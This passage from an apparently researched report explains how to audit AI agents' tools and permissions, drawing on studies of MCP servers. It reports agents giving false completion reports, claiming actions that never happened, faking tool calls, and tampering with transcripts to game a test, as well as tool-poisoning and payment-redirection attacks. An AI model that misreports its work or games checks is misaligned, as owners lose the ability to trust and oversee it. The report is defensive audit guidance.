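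A second test suggests that some of the mismatches DCIChecker missed might be cases of ambiguous functionality. Shi and colleagues altered matching descriptions and code to create 40 mismatches of each type. DCIChecker found only 26 of the 40 for ambiguous functionality, but at least 38 for every other type. People may also disagree about when a description is too vague, so the true share of inconsistent tools depends partly on how strict a reader is about vague language.

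### MCPDiff and the README files

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also arrived at about 13%, but for a different measure. It examined 10,240 servers from three marketplaces with a program called MCPDiff, which traces the chains of function calls in a server's code and uses a language model to summarise what each chain does. A model also extracts the features described in the README file and the manifest, a file that describes the package. MCPDiff converts both sets of features into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compares them, and calculates how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers.

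| Match | Consistency between documentation and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The last two groups make up 13.6% of servers, which Li and colleagues describe as about 13% with substantial mismatches. The similarity to the corrected estimate for DCIChecker is a coincidence. MCPDiff counts whole servers, is designed to ignore overclaiming, and reads the documentation people see rather than the descriptions the server sends to the model.

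One of the paper's examples is longport-mcp, a server for a brokerage. Its documentation mentions access to the broker's interface but leaves out the functions that submit and cancel orders, so a person who read only the README could miss that the agent can trade. But the server may send the model a clear definition of a tool for submitting orders, in which case the owner could find it in the tool list. Another example is mcpx-py, a kit for building MCP servers, which has an undocumented function that can stop any process on the computer. This might be an internal helper that no agent can call, because MCPDiff treats any function that no other function calls as a starting point, whether or not the developer has registered it as a tool.

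Li and colleagues report no test of MCPDiff against human judgments. Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description, and their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their sample. The comparison is somewhat unfair because MCPDiff ignores overclaims, the most common type of mismatch. On the altered tools, the rebuilt version found 38 of 40 data leaks but only 20 of 40 undeclared functions, which MCPDiff is supposed to detect. The 13.6% is therefore best read as a rough measure of the share of servers with incomplete documentation.

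The study also gives reason to doubt that popularity is a sign of quality. Partial and rare matches together make up 13.6% of servers with fewer than 10 stars, 24% of those with 1,000 to 9,999, and 5 of the 19 with 10,000 or more. Popular projects probably have more features, and a README is less likely to cover them all. Li and colleagues emphasise that "rare" matches, the worst category, disappear among the most popular servers, but even at the overall rate of 3.1%, one would expect fewer than one in a group of 19.

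The share of servers with partial or rare matches also varied by marketplace, from 22% on MCP Market to 14% on Smithery and 11% on MCP World. Li and colleagues did not establish why, but the marketplaces may attract different kinds of projects.

### Stale documentation and deception

A mismatch does not show whether the developer was careless or dishonest. Both studies count mismatches regardless of intent, and Shi and colleagues explicitly avoid accusing individual maintainers. No one appears to have measured what share of mismatches is deliberate.

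Carelessness probably explains most mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code. Developers change code and forget to update the description, or describe a planned feature and never add it. The same mistake also recurs across a server's tools, which suggests habit more than deliberate deception. In a study by Bharti that Afsar cites, developers rewrote the registry descriptions of only 8.6% of 19,099 servers over 89 days. This is consistent with neglect, although some of the unchanged descriptions may not have needed updating.

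Developers do have a reason to exaggerate, though. Wang and colleagues had language models choose between servers that did the same job. A server whose description met the study's quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% under an even split. The models favored good descriptions, but a developer who invented a few features might well gain in the same way. Overclaiming could be advertising, somewhere between an honest mistake and an attack.

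Even an alarming case can be hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was supposed to repeat a message back to the user, but also added a secret key from the server's settings. This could be an attempt to steal the key, or code left over from a developer checking that the settings had loaded. The second explanation is more plausible because the key goes into the agent's conversation, not to an address the developer controls. The project's history might help distinguish them. If the description was accurate until the code changed, neglect is more likely. Code that hides its purpose or sends data to an unexplained address is more suspicious.

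Both studies probably undercount deliberate deception, because they rely on published source code. By August 2026, half of the servers in the registry were available only remotely, according to Afsar's count. A user can't see what such a server runs, and a dishonest operator could publish harmless code and run something else. The studies would also miss tool poisoning, an attack in which the description contains instructions meant to manipulate the model. For example, a weather tool might return accurate forecasts while its description includes an instruction to read the user's password file first. Comparing the description of the tool's function with its code would reveal no mismatch.

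An undisclosed upload exposes the same documents whether or not the developer meant to hide it. Intent matters to the documents' owner mainly after the upload is discovered, because an honest developer will probably fix the tool's description when someone reports it, while a dishonest one may hide the behaviour better.

### What developers disclose about whole agents

The studies so far cover public tools, most of them from small projects. For finished agents from large companies, the best source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a survey of what developers publish. It covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, 5 browser agents, and 13 platforms that businesses use to build agents.

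Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, using only public information and without testing the agents' behaviour. A second annotator reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but there were substantive comments on only four agents. The experts found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty, and in how agents identify themselves and behave towards websites and other systems.

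| What developers had disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| Limits on the permissions or actions of tools | 8 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card (a safety report) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Developers usually disclose an agent's tools, but only in broad terms. The Index lists Claude Code's possible actions as the file system, shell commands and MCP. This is accurate, but shell commands and MCP are open-ended. The developers of the 20 agents that support MCP cannot publish a complete list of tools because each user or company can add more.

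Developers document permissions less consistently. Developers of command-line agents tend to explain which actions need the user's approval, and browser agents' documentation often mentions confirmations for payments or logins. But the Index found no documented safeguards for nine agents. For seven of the 13 business platforms, the documentation described optional safeguards that a customer could set up, but no sandbox. With an agent like the office assistant, the customer would then have to find out what run_shell could reach.

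Testing is the least documented of the three. The count of four system cards is generous because it includes Claude Code, whose entry relies on the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card has a section on the misuse of agents, but a model's test results apply only partly to an agent because they may not cover the agent's tools, memory and approval settings. The AI Agent Index (2025) reports on its website that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

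Companies differ widely in how much safety information they publish. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot's Kimi agent had information in one. On average, 66% of the safety fields were empty for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

A company with an empty field may have tested its product but kept the results private or shared them only with customers. The annotators read only English and Chinese, so they may have missed results in other languages. The snapshot is also nearly a year old. Since then, for example, Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier that handles most of Claude Code's permission prompts. Still, a customer deciding what to allow can't use test results that the developer keeps secret.

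For business platforms, better disclosure by the developer would solve only part of the problem. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer. HubSpot, for example, supplies templates and connections for its Breeze agents, and the customer chooses the instructions, tools and triggers without being able to inspect the underlying model. HubSpot can't foresee every combination, so only the company that deploys the agent can record which tools it has and whose credentials they use.

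## Can an agent accurately report its own tools and permissions?

A company compiling that record could start by asking the agent. An employee might ask the office assistant which tools it has, what it may do with them, and how well it can use them. All three answers would be equally fluent, but the model has much better evidence for the first than for the other two.

| Question | What the model can draw on | What it usually lacks |
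|---|---|---|
| Which tools do you have? | The definitions in its context (E) | Tools that the host loads only on demand, and the tools of sub-agents |
| What may you do with them? | Tool descriptions, rules in the system prompt, and errors from earlier calls | The scope of its credentials, the host's policy and the sandbox's limits (P) |
| How well can you do it? | Whatever it absorbed in training, and results so far in the session | A record of its past successes and failures |

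Its list of tools should be the easiest thing for an agent to report, because the list is in the text that the model is processing. But a correct answer may soon become outdated. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, the available tools depend on which part of the system is handling the current turn, so accurate answers on two different turns could differ.

Permissions are much harder to report than tools, because the model can't see the credentials its tools use. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), an agent usually can't query a tool for its limits or side effects either. An agent with a shell could run a command to look up its account's rights, but that would be a test of its permissions, not a self-report.

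*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a permission can ask an agent that has it to act on its behalf, or can launch a new agent to do so. A complete report of what an agent can do would therefore have to include what those other agents can do, which the agent often can't see.

"May" can also refer either to what the rules allow or to what would work. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts and unrestricted shells. One researcher, who was not its owner, asked an agent called Jarvis to correct a bank account number by editing the stored emails directly. Jarvis refused, citing ethical concerns and technical constraints. The refusal was right, but Jarvis shared storage with the email server and may well have been able to make the change.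 Anyone who took the refusal to mean that Jarvis lacked permission might have left a capability off the inventory.

### How a list of tools goes wrong

- Omission: the assistant says that it can search the web, handle email and look up customers, and leaves out run_shell. Or it names run_shell without mentioning that a shell can delete files.
- Invention: the assistant offers to add an appointment to a calendar that it can't reach.
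- Stale information: as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns, an agent that installs plugins, connects new MCP servers or starts unlisted sub-agents outgrows whatever someone approved. It also outgrows any list it gave earlier. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own file of notes on tools, which the software put into the model's context on every turn, so an agent could end up answering from its own outdated notes.
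- Instructions not to disclose: a developer may tell the model to keep its tools confidential. The model may then refuse to answer, or give a shortened list that looks complete.
- Deliberate misstatement: a model might hide a tool to avoid losing it, or because an attacker's planted text told it to.

If the model's list omits run_shell, the employee can't tell from the answer alone whether the model left the tool out by mistake, followed the developer's instructions or concealed it.

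### Invented tools

Invention is the best studied of these errors. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on requests that called for 296 different tools, none of which the models had. In one condition, the model had no tools and the user asked it to use one by name. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each reply made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

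| Model | No tools: standard version | No tools: reasoning version | Irrelevant tool: standard version | Irrelevant tool: reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

The reasoning versions, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did worse in every case. To find out why, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with and without reasoning before it acted. Training with reasoning raised the rate at which the model invented tools when it had none from 35% to 90%, while training without it raised the rate only to 41%. Telling the model trained with reasoning not to use tools it didn't have only lowered the rate to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest replies cut the rate to 56%, but also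 lowered its score on ordinary tool use from 0.45 to 0.34.

These rates probably overstate how often a current agent would invent a tool when asked for a list. The models are small and fairly old, and a user who names a tool implies that it exists. Larger models with suitable tools seem to do far better. *CRM-Agent-Bench* analyzed 2,176 runs by 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5, and found only six that ended in a call to a nonexistent tool.

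Tool calls are also easier to check than statements about tools. The software in *ToolRLA* (2026) checks the name of every tool the model calls against a registry and returns an error for unknown names. This check, a full tool list in the prompt and training on how to recover from errors together cut invented calls from about 8% to under 1%. No such check applies when the model only mentions a tool to a user. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) examined what four open models wrote after a tool had returned its result. In 23% of 2,155 faulty replies, the models claimed or offered an action that no available tool could perform, such as making a booking. The share among all replies would be much lower, but a user who reads such an offer has no reason to doubt it.

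### Scoring a self-report

No published study appears to have given models a known set of tools and asked them to list it. The closest, *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026), asked 18 models to name the tools required for each of 1,076 tasks, without carrying out the tasks. On tasks that needed outside tools, the named and required sets overlapped almost completely, with scores of 99% for GPT-4o and 97% for GPT-5. On the 398 tasks that a model could do unaided, such as translation, the right answer was to name no tools. GPT-5 did so 94% of the time, GPT-4o 24%, and one version of Qwen3 only 8%.

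This suggests that models can accurately read tool names from their context, at least when a task involves no more than three tools. It also suggests that many models name a tool simply because it is available. The tools a model names can also differ from the ones it then uses. When GPT-5 carried out the 398 tasks, it went without tools in only 59% of them.

A direct test would be easy to score with two standard measures:

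precision = real tools named / all tools named

recall = real tools named / all tools the agent has

Suppose the office assistant names five of its six tools and adds a calendar tool that doesn't exist. Five of the six tools it named are real, so its precision is 5/6. It named five of the six tools it has, so its recall is also 5/6. Li, Yue and colleagues use an overlap score, which divides the number of correctly named tools by the number of distinct tools in the actual and reported lists combined. Here that gives 5/7.

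For security, recall matters more than precision, and some missing tools matter more than others. An assistant that omits only search_web has a recall of 5/6, and so does one that omits only run_shell. A tester should therefore also report recall for the high-risk tools alone. If those are send_email, run_shell and delete_file, the assistant that omits run_shell scores 2/3.

The tester must also decide which list counts as true. If an administrator has switched off delete_file, an assistant that names the other five tools scores perfectly against E, although it can still delete files through the shell. To score reported permissions, someone has to draw up a separate list of operations and resources from the credentials. The tester also needs a rule for vague answers, since "I can manage your email" might count as read_email, send_email or both.

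A good test would repeat the question in fresh sessions and in different words, vary the number of tools, remove one midway through a session, and sometimes instruct the model to keep its tools confidential. The host assembles E itself, so the correct list of exposed tools is very easy to collect.

### Predicting success

Researchers have tested models' judgments of their own skill much more thoroughly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

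In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine contracts in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

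Newer models still overestimate their abilities. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the gap between predicted and actual success on command-line tasks ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two test sets to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one. Agents can be overconfident even after the work is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent judging completed work predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Overconfidence also affects delegation. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models that could either solve a query or delegate it kept more queries than they could solve.

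An owner can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), models reversed their answers about whether a task was feasible in over 45% of cases when the task changed slightly. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question they would probably get wrong, and nearly all wrote factual questions they could clearly answer.

A model's estimates may therefore help to rank tasks, but the percentages are unreliable. An owner who uses them to decide what to delegate will delegate too much, while one who uses them to estimate what damage an agent could do will, if anything, be too cautious.

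### Reports on finished work

There is much more evidence on whether agents accurately report what they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. The files fitted within every model's context window, and agents were asked to explain how they had scoped their reviews. Software identified from the transcript which files the agent had read, and a language model judged whether the agent's report was open about any gaps. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in a tool's output, which is a lenient standard.

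In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. The combined share of incomplete runs with these misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

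Requiring agents to delegate to sub-agents did not fix the reporting. In a separate experiment with six models, agents read more of the files when they had to delegate, but they still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model.

The exact rates don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

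False reports also occur in more ordinary office work. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a joint evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. They ran three unnamed models through 12 routine tasks, using tools connected through MCP. When they reviewed transcripts, they found agents claiming actions that the tool calls contradicted. They give examples but no rate:

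- An agent emailed a new employee that the handbook was attached. It had sent no attachment, and had noted two steps earlier that it would not be able to attach the file.
- An agent booking a flight said it could see a message confirming payment, which the browser had never shown. It then put two unconfirmed flights in the user's calendar.
- An agent handling a refund reported that it had not revealed the customer's internal risk flags, just after sending them to the customer.

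Shapira and colleagues saw similar behaviour. An agent called Ash reported that it had deleted a secret when the data was still recoverable. Some agents turned brief requests into background processes that would never stop, and then reported success. The researchers attribute part of the problem to a missing "self-model", meaning that the agents could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence. That would explain these cases, but the study did not test it, and the agents' software was full of bugs at the time.

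Most of these false reports could be mistakes, but some false records are hard to explain that way. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried out ways to tamper with the transcripts. METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

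This evidence applies only partly to tool lists. A review can involve dozens of steps, while a tool list is a short text that the model can copy. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that merely looks complete, but there is no obvious equivalent reward for naming an extra tool. Overclaiming also exaggerates what the agent did, whereas the most dangerous error in an inventory is an omission.

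Still, the transcript was also in the agent's context, so having the facts available doesn't guarantee an accurate report. The findings apply most directly to exercised capabilities (U), so an owner who wants to know which tools the assistant used last month should read the logs.

### Why it is still worth asking

Asking an agent about its tools takes a minute, and it works on a closed product whose code and settings the customer can't inspect. It's better to ask for every tool's exact name and arguments than to ask "Do you have a calendar tool?", which can lead the model to invent one. Asking what each tool could do in the worst case may also prompt the model to mention that run_shell can delete files.

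A discrepancy between the vendor's list of tools and the assistant's is informative whichever list is wrong. Suppose the vendor's web page advertises web search, email and customer look-ups, but the assistant also names run_shell. Either the page is incomplete or the model has made up a tool, and the vendor should be able to say which. A common name like run_shell is easy to invent, so the employee should repeat the question in a new session. If the assistant gives the same name and the same detailed arguments, the tool is probably real.

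Agreement between the two lists is less reassuring, because both may rest on the same inaccurate tool descriptions.

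## How can an inventory be checked against actual permissions?

To know what the agent is permitted to do (P), an owner needs evidence other than descriptions: the code that runs, the rights attached to each credential, and the result of trying an operation on something harmless.

### When a call goes through

A call succeeds only if four layers all allow it. The server's code must perform the operation, the credential must authorise it, the host's policy must let the call pass, and the sandbox, if there is one, must not block it. If the owner counts in pairs of an operation and a resource, the effective permission of a tool t is an intersection:

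P(t) = code(t) ∩ credential(t) ∩ host policy(t) ∩ sandbox(t)

The agent's total reach is the union over its tools:

P = P(t₁) ∪ P(t₂) ∪ … ∪ P(tₙ)

A single strict layer can stop a call, but the operation may still be possible through another tool. Suppose query_customers uses a database account that can delete records. The tool passes on any query, the host has no rule about query text, and the database runs on a company server that a sandbox on the laptop doesn't protect. The assistant can then delete customer records. Restricting the tool's code, the account or the host's policy would prevent this, unless another tool can reach the same database.

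For read_email, the code is stricter than the credential. The mailbox token can also send mail, but the tool's code only fetches messages, so sending is not part of P(read_email). However, the assistant also has run_shell, which works under the employee's user account and can read any key that account can open. If the email server keeps its token in a file on the laptop, a shell command can use it to send mail and bypass any approval the owner attached to send_email. For a shell, credential(t) therefore covers every credential the shell can reach, including those meant for other tools.

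The union can still be too small if the owner works it out only once, because one call can change what a later call can do. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The server's git_init tool could turn any writable folder into a Git repository, including the one that holds the user's private login keys. The server's other tools, which would have found no repository there before that call, could then read the keys as ordinary repository files.

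### The host's policy is often missing

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* distinguishes exposing a tool from authorising a call. It audits the public code of popular agent software: LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which are used to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer limit which tools or actions are available, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before running it.

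In a demonstration, LangChain's default code carried out a request in a fixed model output to redirect a simulated shop's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add their own check, so the finding doesn't apply to every product built on these defaults. But an owner who hasn't found a specific rule in the host should assume that the host's policy allows everything.

The same paper offers ScopeGate, a check that sits between the model and the tools. It refuses a call if the tool is not in the policy, if a restricted argument is not on an approved list, if an amount is above a ceiling, or if the call lacks a required key that prevents accidental repeats. It also refuses the call if the check itself fails. The operator has to write the policy, because an attacker who can influence the model could otherwise influence the policy too.

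ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attacks. In a second test, an attacking model learned the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Ten harmless calls all went through, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%. One author wrote both the check and the test suite, so outside testing could well find gaps. The suite did expose a mistake in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers never treat as larger than a limit.

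### The procedure

1. List the tools that each server returns, using the agent's own credentials, and fix the server's version.
2. Read the code for sensitive operations, such as deleting files, running commands and sending data.
3. Read the grants: OAuth scopes (the kinds of operation that a login token allows), cloud roles, database roles, the folders a sandbox can see, and network rules.
4. Try the doubtful operations in a sandbox, on test resources that nobody minds losing.
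5. Compare the results with the logs.
6. Repeat the relevant steps after every change.

The first three steps suggest what to test in the fourth. An owner who starts with testing would probably never think to test whether a tool for reading customer records can also delete them.

### Fixing the version and reading the code

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that MCP has no built-in way to confirm that a tool is still the one somebody approved. The owner can install a specific version instead of whichever is newest, and store a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) of every tool definition. Neither measure is complete, because some servers load part of their code from elsewhere when they start, and the owner can hash only a remote server's tool definitions, not its code.

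Reading the code for risky operations is a broader check than DCIChecker's comparison of code with descriptions, because an operation can be risky even if the description mentions it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early large-scale count of such operations in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searching the code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions.

| Resource | Servers that use it | Share |
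|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System (running programs, changing settings) | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Other methods give very different figures for files. Huang, Tang and colleagues had a language model judge 4,806 servers from summaries of their tools, and it found signs of file access in 44%. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, had models read the code of 296 popular servers and concluded that 74% need to read files. Popular servers may do more than others. The search for known functions also skipped the outside libraries that servers rely on, so it would miss some indirect access. A model, on the other hand, may list access that a server doesn't need. An owner therefore shouldn't treat one scan as a complete list.

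A check also needs to cover the agent's written instructions, which a scanner that looks only for function calls would miss. *SkillScope* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. It found that the plain-language instructions were the main source of over-privileged behaviour.

### Permission manifests

A permission manifest is a file that lists the resources a program needs, like the permissions a phone app requests. Bühler and colleagues built a program that writes one for an MCP server from its code and documentation. A small model drafts five manifests, choosing from a fixed set of permissions that includes reading files, running commands and reaching the network. A larger model then checks the drafts against the code and merges them. Generating a manifest cost about 17 cents.

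Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure covers only the 21 that maintainers either accepted or rejected. They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. Seventeen maintainers accepted theirs, four rejected theirs, and four were still discussing them. No maintainer reported a missing capability, but this is weak evidence that none was missing, because a busy maintainer may not notice what a plausible list omits.

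A second test supports that doubt. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, and the program matched them on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96%. Most of those decisions were easy, because a typical server needs only a few of the 17 capabilities. Omissions were clearly the more common error, with the program missing a capability the researchers had listed in 23 of the 29 mismatches. If these servers need about as many capabilities as the other popular ones, the program missed roughly one in seven of the capabilities listed by hand. This estimate is rough, and it doesn't fit well with the 96% recall that the paper also reports.

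Omissions are less dangerous if software enforces the manifest, because a missing permission then causes a failure that someone will notice. Bühler and colleagues' enforcement program runs each server in a container, a closed-off environment that starts with no access, and allows only the access that the manifest lists and the user approves. This stopped a maps server that had secretly switched to an attacker's address, but not an attack that inserted a malicious command into a database query, because the server was allowed to use the database. A container would therefore do little about query_customers, where the problem is the database account's permissions.

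Website owners could also publish manifests. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes a file that lists the links and buttons visiting agents may use, and a tool that generates the file by crawling the site. The file can't block a click by itself, so it reduces P only if the agent's host enforces it.

### Reading the grants

This step is possible even when a server's code is secret. A company may not be able to see how a remote email tool works, but its mail system records the scopes that the employee granted the tool.

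Google and Microsoft publish tables of the operations that each scope allows. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) uses these tables to find every operation that a set of grants allows, again by taking the union across scopes. Permission names and official risk levels are a poor substitute for the tables. For example, Microsoft gives two permissions for its business services the same privilege level, 4 out of 4, although one gives access to 355 endpoints (addresses at which software accepts requests) and the other to 11.

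The tables also show that a task may have no single smallest sufficient grant. To read the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service, an agent can use either a BigQuery scope that allows 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 operations across 27 services. The first can do more damage, but the second can leak more, and neither set contains the other, so the owner has to decide which danger matters more. Xu found at least two such alternatives for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft's interface and 3% on Google's. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the shares among real tasks may differ.

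*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that whichever scope the owner chooses, the service can't distinguish an action the user requested from any other action the scope allows.

The owner should also check which programs can use a granted permission. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), many MCP servers require authorization once, store the result, and don't tie it to the program that requested access. Some don't check authorization at all. A second agent that connects to the same server may therefore inherit the first one's access. The owner can test for this by connecting a different program and seeing whether the server requires a new login.

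### Probing with harmless resources

A probe tries an operation to see whether it works. Huang, Tang and colleagues' program, MCP-FSD, uses probes to find tools that read files they have no business reading. It first infers which folders a tool needs, then plants a fake credential outside them and runs three tests:

- A malicious request without a sandbox must return the fake credential, which shows that the hole is real.
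- An ordinary request inside a sandbox must work, which shows that the sandbox's rules leave the tool usable.
- The malicious request inside the same sandbox must fail, which shows that the rules close the hole.

The program confirmed 150 cases this way. The researchers also ran all three tests on git_add, a tool in Anthropic's Git server that prepares files for saving. When given a path that led outside the repository, git_add accepted the file, and a second tool that displays pending changes then printed the file's contents. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. The 150 cases don't show how common such flaws are, because they came from servers that the program could install and that had already looked suspicious.

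A successful probe is the strongest evidence in the procedure, because it shows that every layer let the operation through. A failed probe is much weaker evidence, because a different form of the same request might succeed. In six of the 150 cases, the request worked only when the program wrapped the path in a valid document of the type the tool expected, and a bare path would have produced an error. MCP-FSD can also miss an effect that never appears in the tool's reply, so a tester checking for unwanted writes or deletions has to inspect the files or database afterwards.

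Probing a server and reading its code find different things. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tried both on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Their code scanner flagged the two written in Python but missed the seven written in JavaScript, a language it couldn't yet analyse. Their sandbox, which sends hostile inputs and records what the server does, flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score despite having quite different flaws, so the sandbox may have been detecting behaviour they share. The test included no safe servers, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

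For the office assistant, the owner could copy the customer database, fill the copy with invented customer records, and try to delete one with query_customers. The copy must have the same database role as the original, or the probe would test only the tool's code, not the real permission. Other probes could send a message to an address that the owner controls and use run_shell to open a planted file of fake passwords. If the owner hides risky tools from the model, as Iyer and Babu suggest, the owner could also call a hidden tool by name to see whether the host rejects it.

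### Testing an agent against its card

Another company's agent may publish only an agent card, with no tool list, code or permission grants. Red Hat built AgentTrust for this situation. It generates three kinds of request from the skills on the card. If the card offers customer look-ups, an in-scope request might ask when a contract ends, and an out-of-scope request might ask for a poem. A near-miss might ask the agent to correct a customer's address, which sounds like the declared skill but requires writing to the database.

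AgentTrust uses a language model to score each reply from 0 to 1 for how well the agent stayed within its declared skills. If the agent's records are available, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. A single use of a tool that matches no declared skill reduces the agent's overall score to zero. Using a declared tool for an out-of-scope request halves the score for that reply. A reply scores zero if the agent answers from memory when it would normally have used a tool, such as reporting the weather without looking it up.

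The tool records matter most when they contradict the agent's reply. An agent may politely refuse a request after calling an undeclared tool, and a tester who saw only the text would score it highly. Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near-misses but publishes no rates. It also acknowledges that the judging model may share the agent's blind spots, and that when an agent has dozens of legitimate tools, ordinary requests may never trigger some of them.

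AgentTrust tests what an agent chooses to do, so its results describe exercised capabilities (U). An agent's refusal to perform an operation, such as Jarvis's refusal to edit stored emails, does not justify removing that operation from P.

### Comparing with the logs

Logs show what the agent has done, provided they record results. *AgentTriage* (2026), a system for diagnosing agent incidents, warns that a recorded request doesn't prove that the action took effect. For example, the assistant's log might contain forty calls to search_web that all failed. The owner should therefore compare the host's log with the mail system's and the database's logs, which record what reached each system. Those logs may also reveal actions that bypassed the host, such as mail sent by a shell command.

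Some hosts make checking an inventory against actual permissions easier. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that treats each call as a proposal by the model, has the host authorise or refuse it, and keeps a structured, replayable record. The paper doesn't measure how well the software works.

An action's absence from the logs proves very little. An assistant that has never deleted a customer record may lack the permission, or nobody may have asked it to. Three months of logs would also miss anything the company does only at the end of the year. But logs can show that the inventory is wrong. If they contain a successful action that is not in P, either the owner has overlooked a permission or somebody has since withdrawn it.

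### Reconciling the office assistant

Suppose the owner has carried out these steps for the office assistant, taking D from the six tool definitions and U from three months of logs.

| Operation | D | P | U | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web with search_web | Yes | No | No | The key has expired, and every logged call failed |
| Read the mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mail system's log |
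| Send mail with send_email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mail system's log |
| Send mail without send_email | No | Yes | No | read_email's token can send, and run_shell can open the file that holds it |
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Database log |
| Delete customer records | No | Yes | No | The database role allows it, and a probe deleted an invented customer |
| Delete files | Yes | Yes | No | A probe deleted a test file |
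| Convert documents with run_shell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shell log |
| Run any other shell command | Yes | Yes | No | The rights of the employee's account |

Subtracting one set from another gives three lists of problems.

P − D = {send mail without send_email, delete customer records}

This list shows undeclared power, and it is the most urgent one because nobody has made a decision about anything on it. The best remedy is usually to remove the power at its source. A database administrator can give query_customers a read-only role, and the mail administrator can issue read_email its own read-only token. Rewriting the description of query_customers to mention deletion would also make the inventory accurate, but that makes sense only if the assistant needs to delete customers, and the tool would then need a higher risk label.

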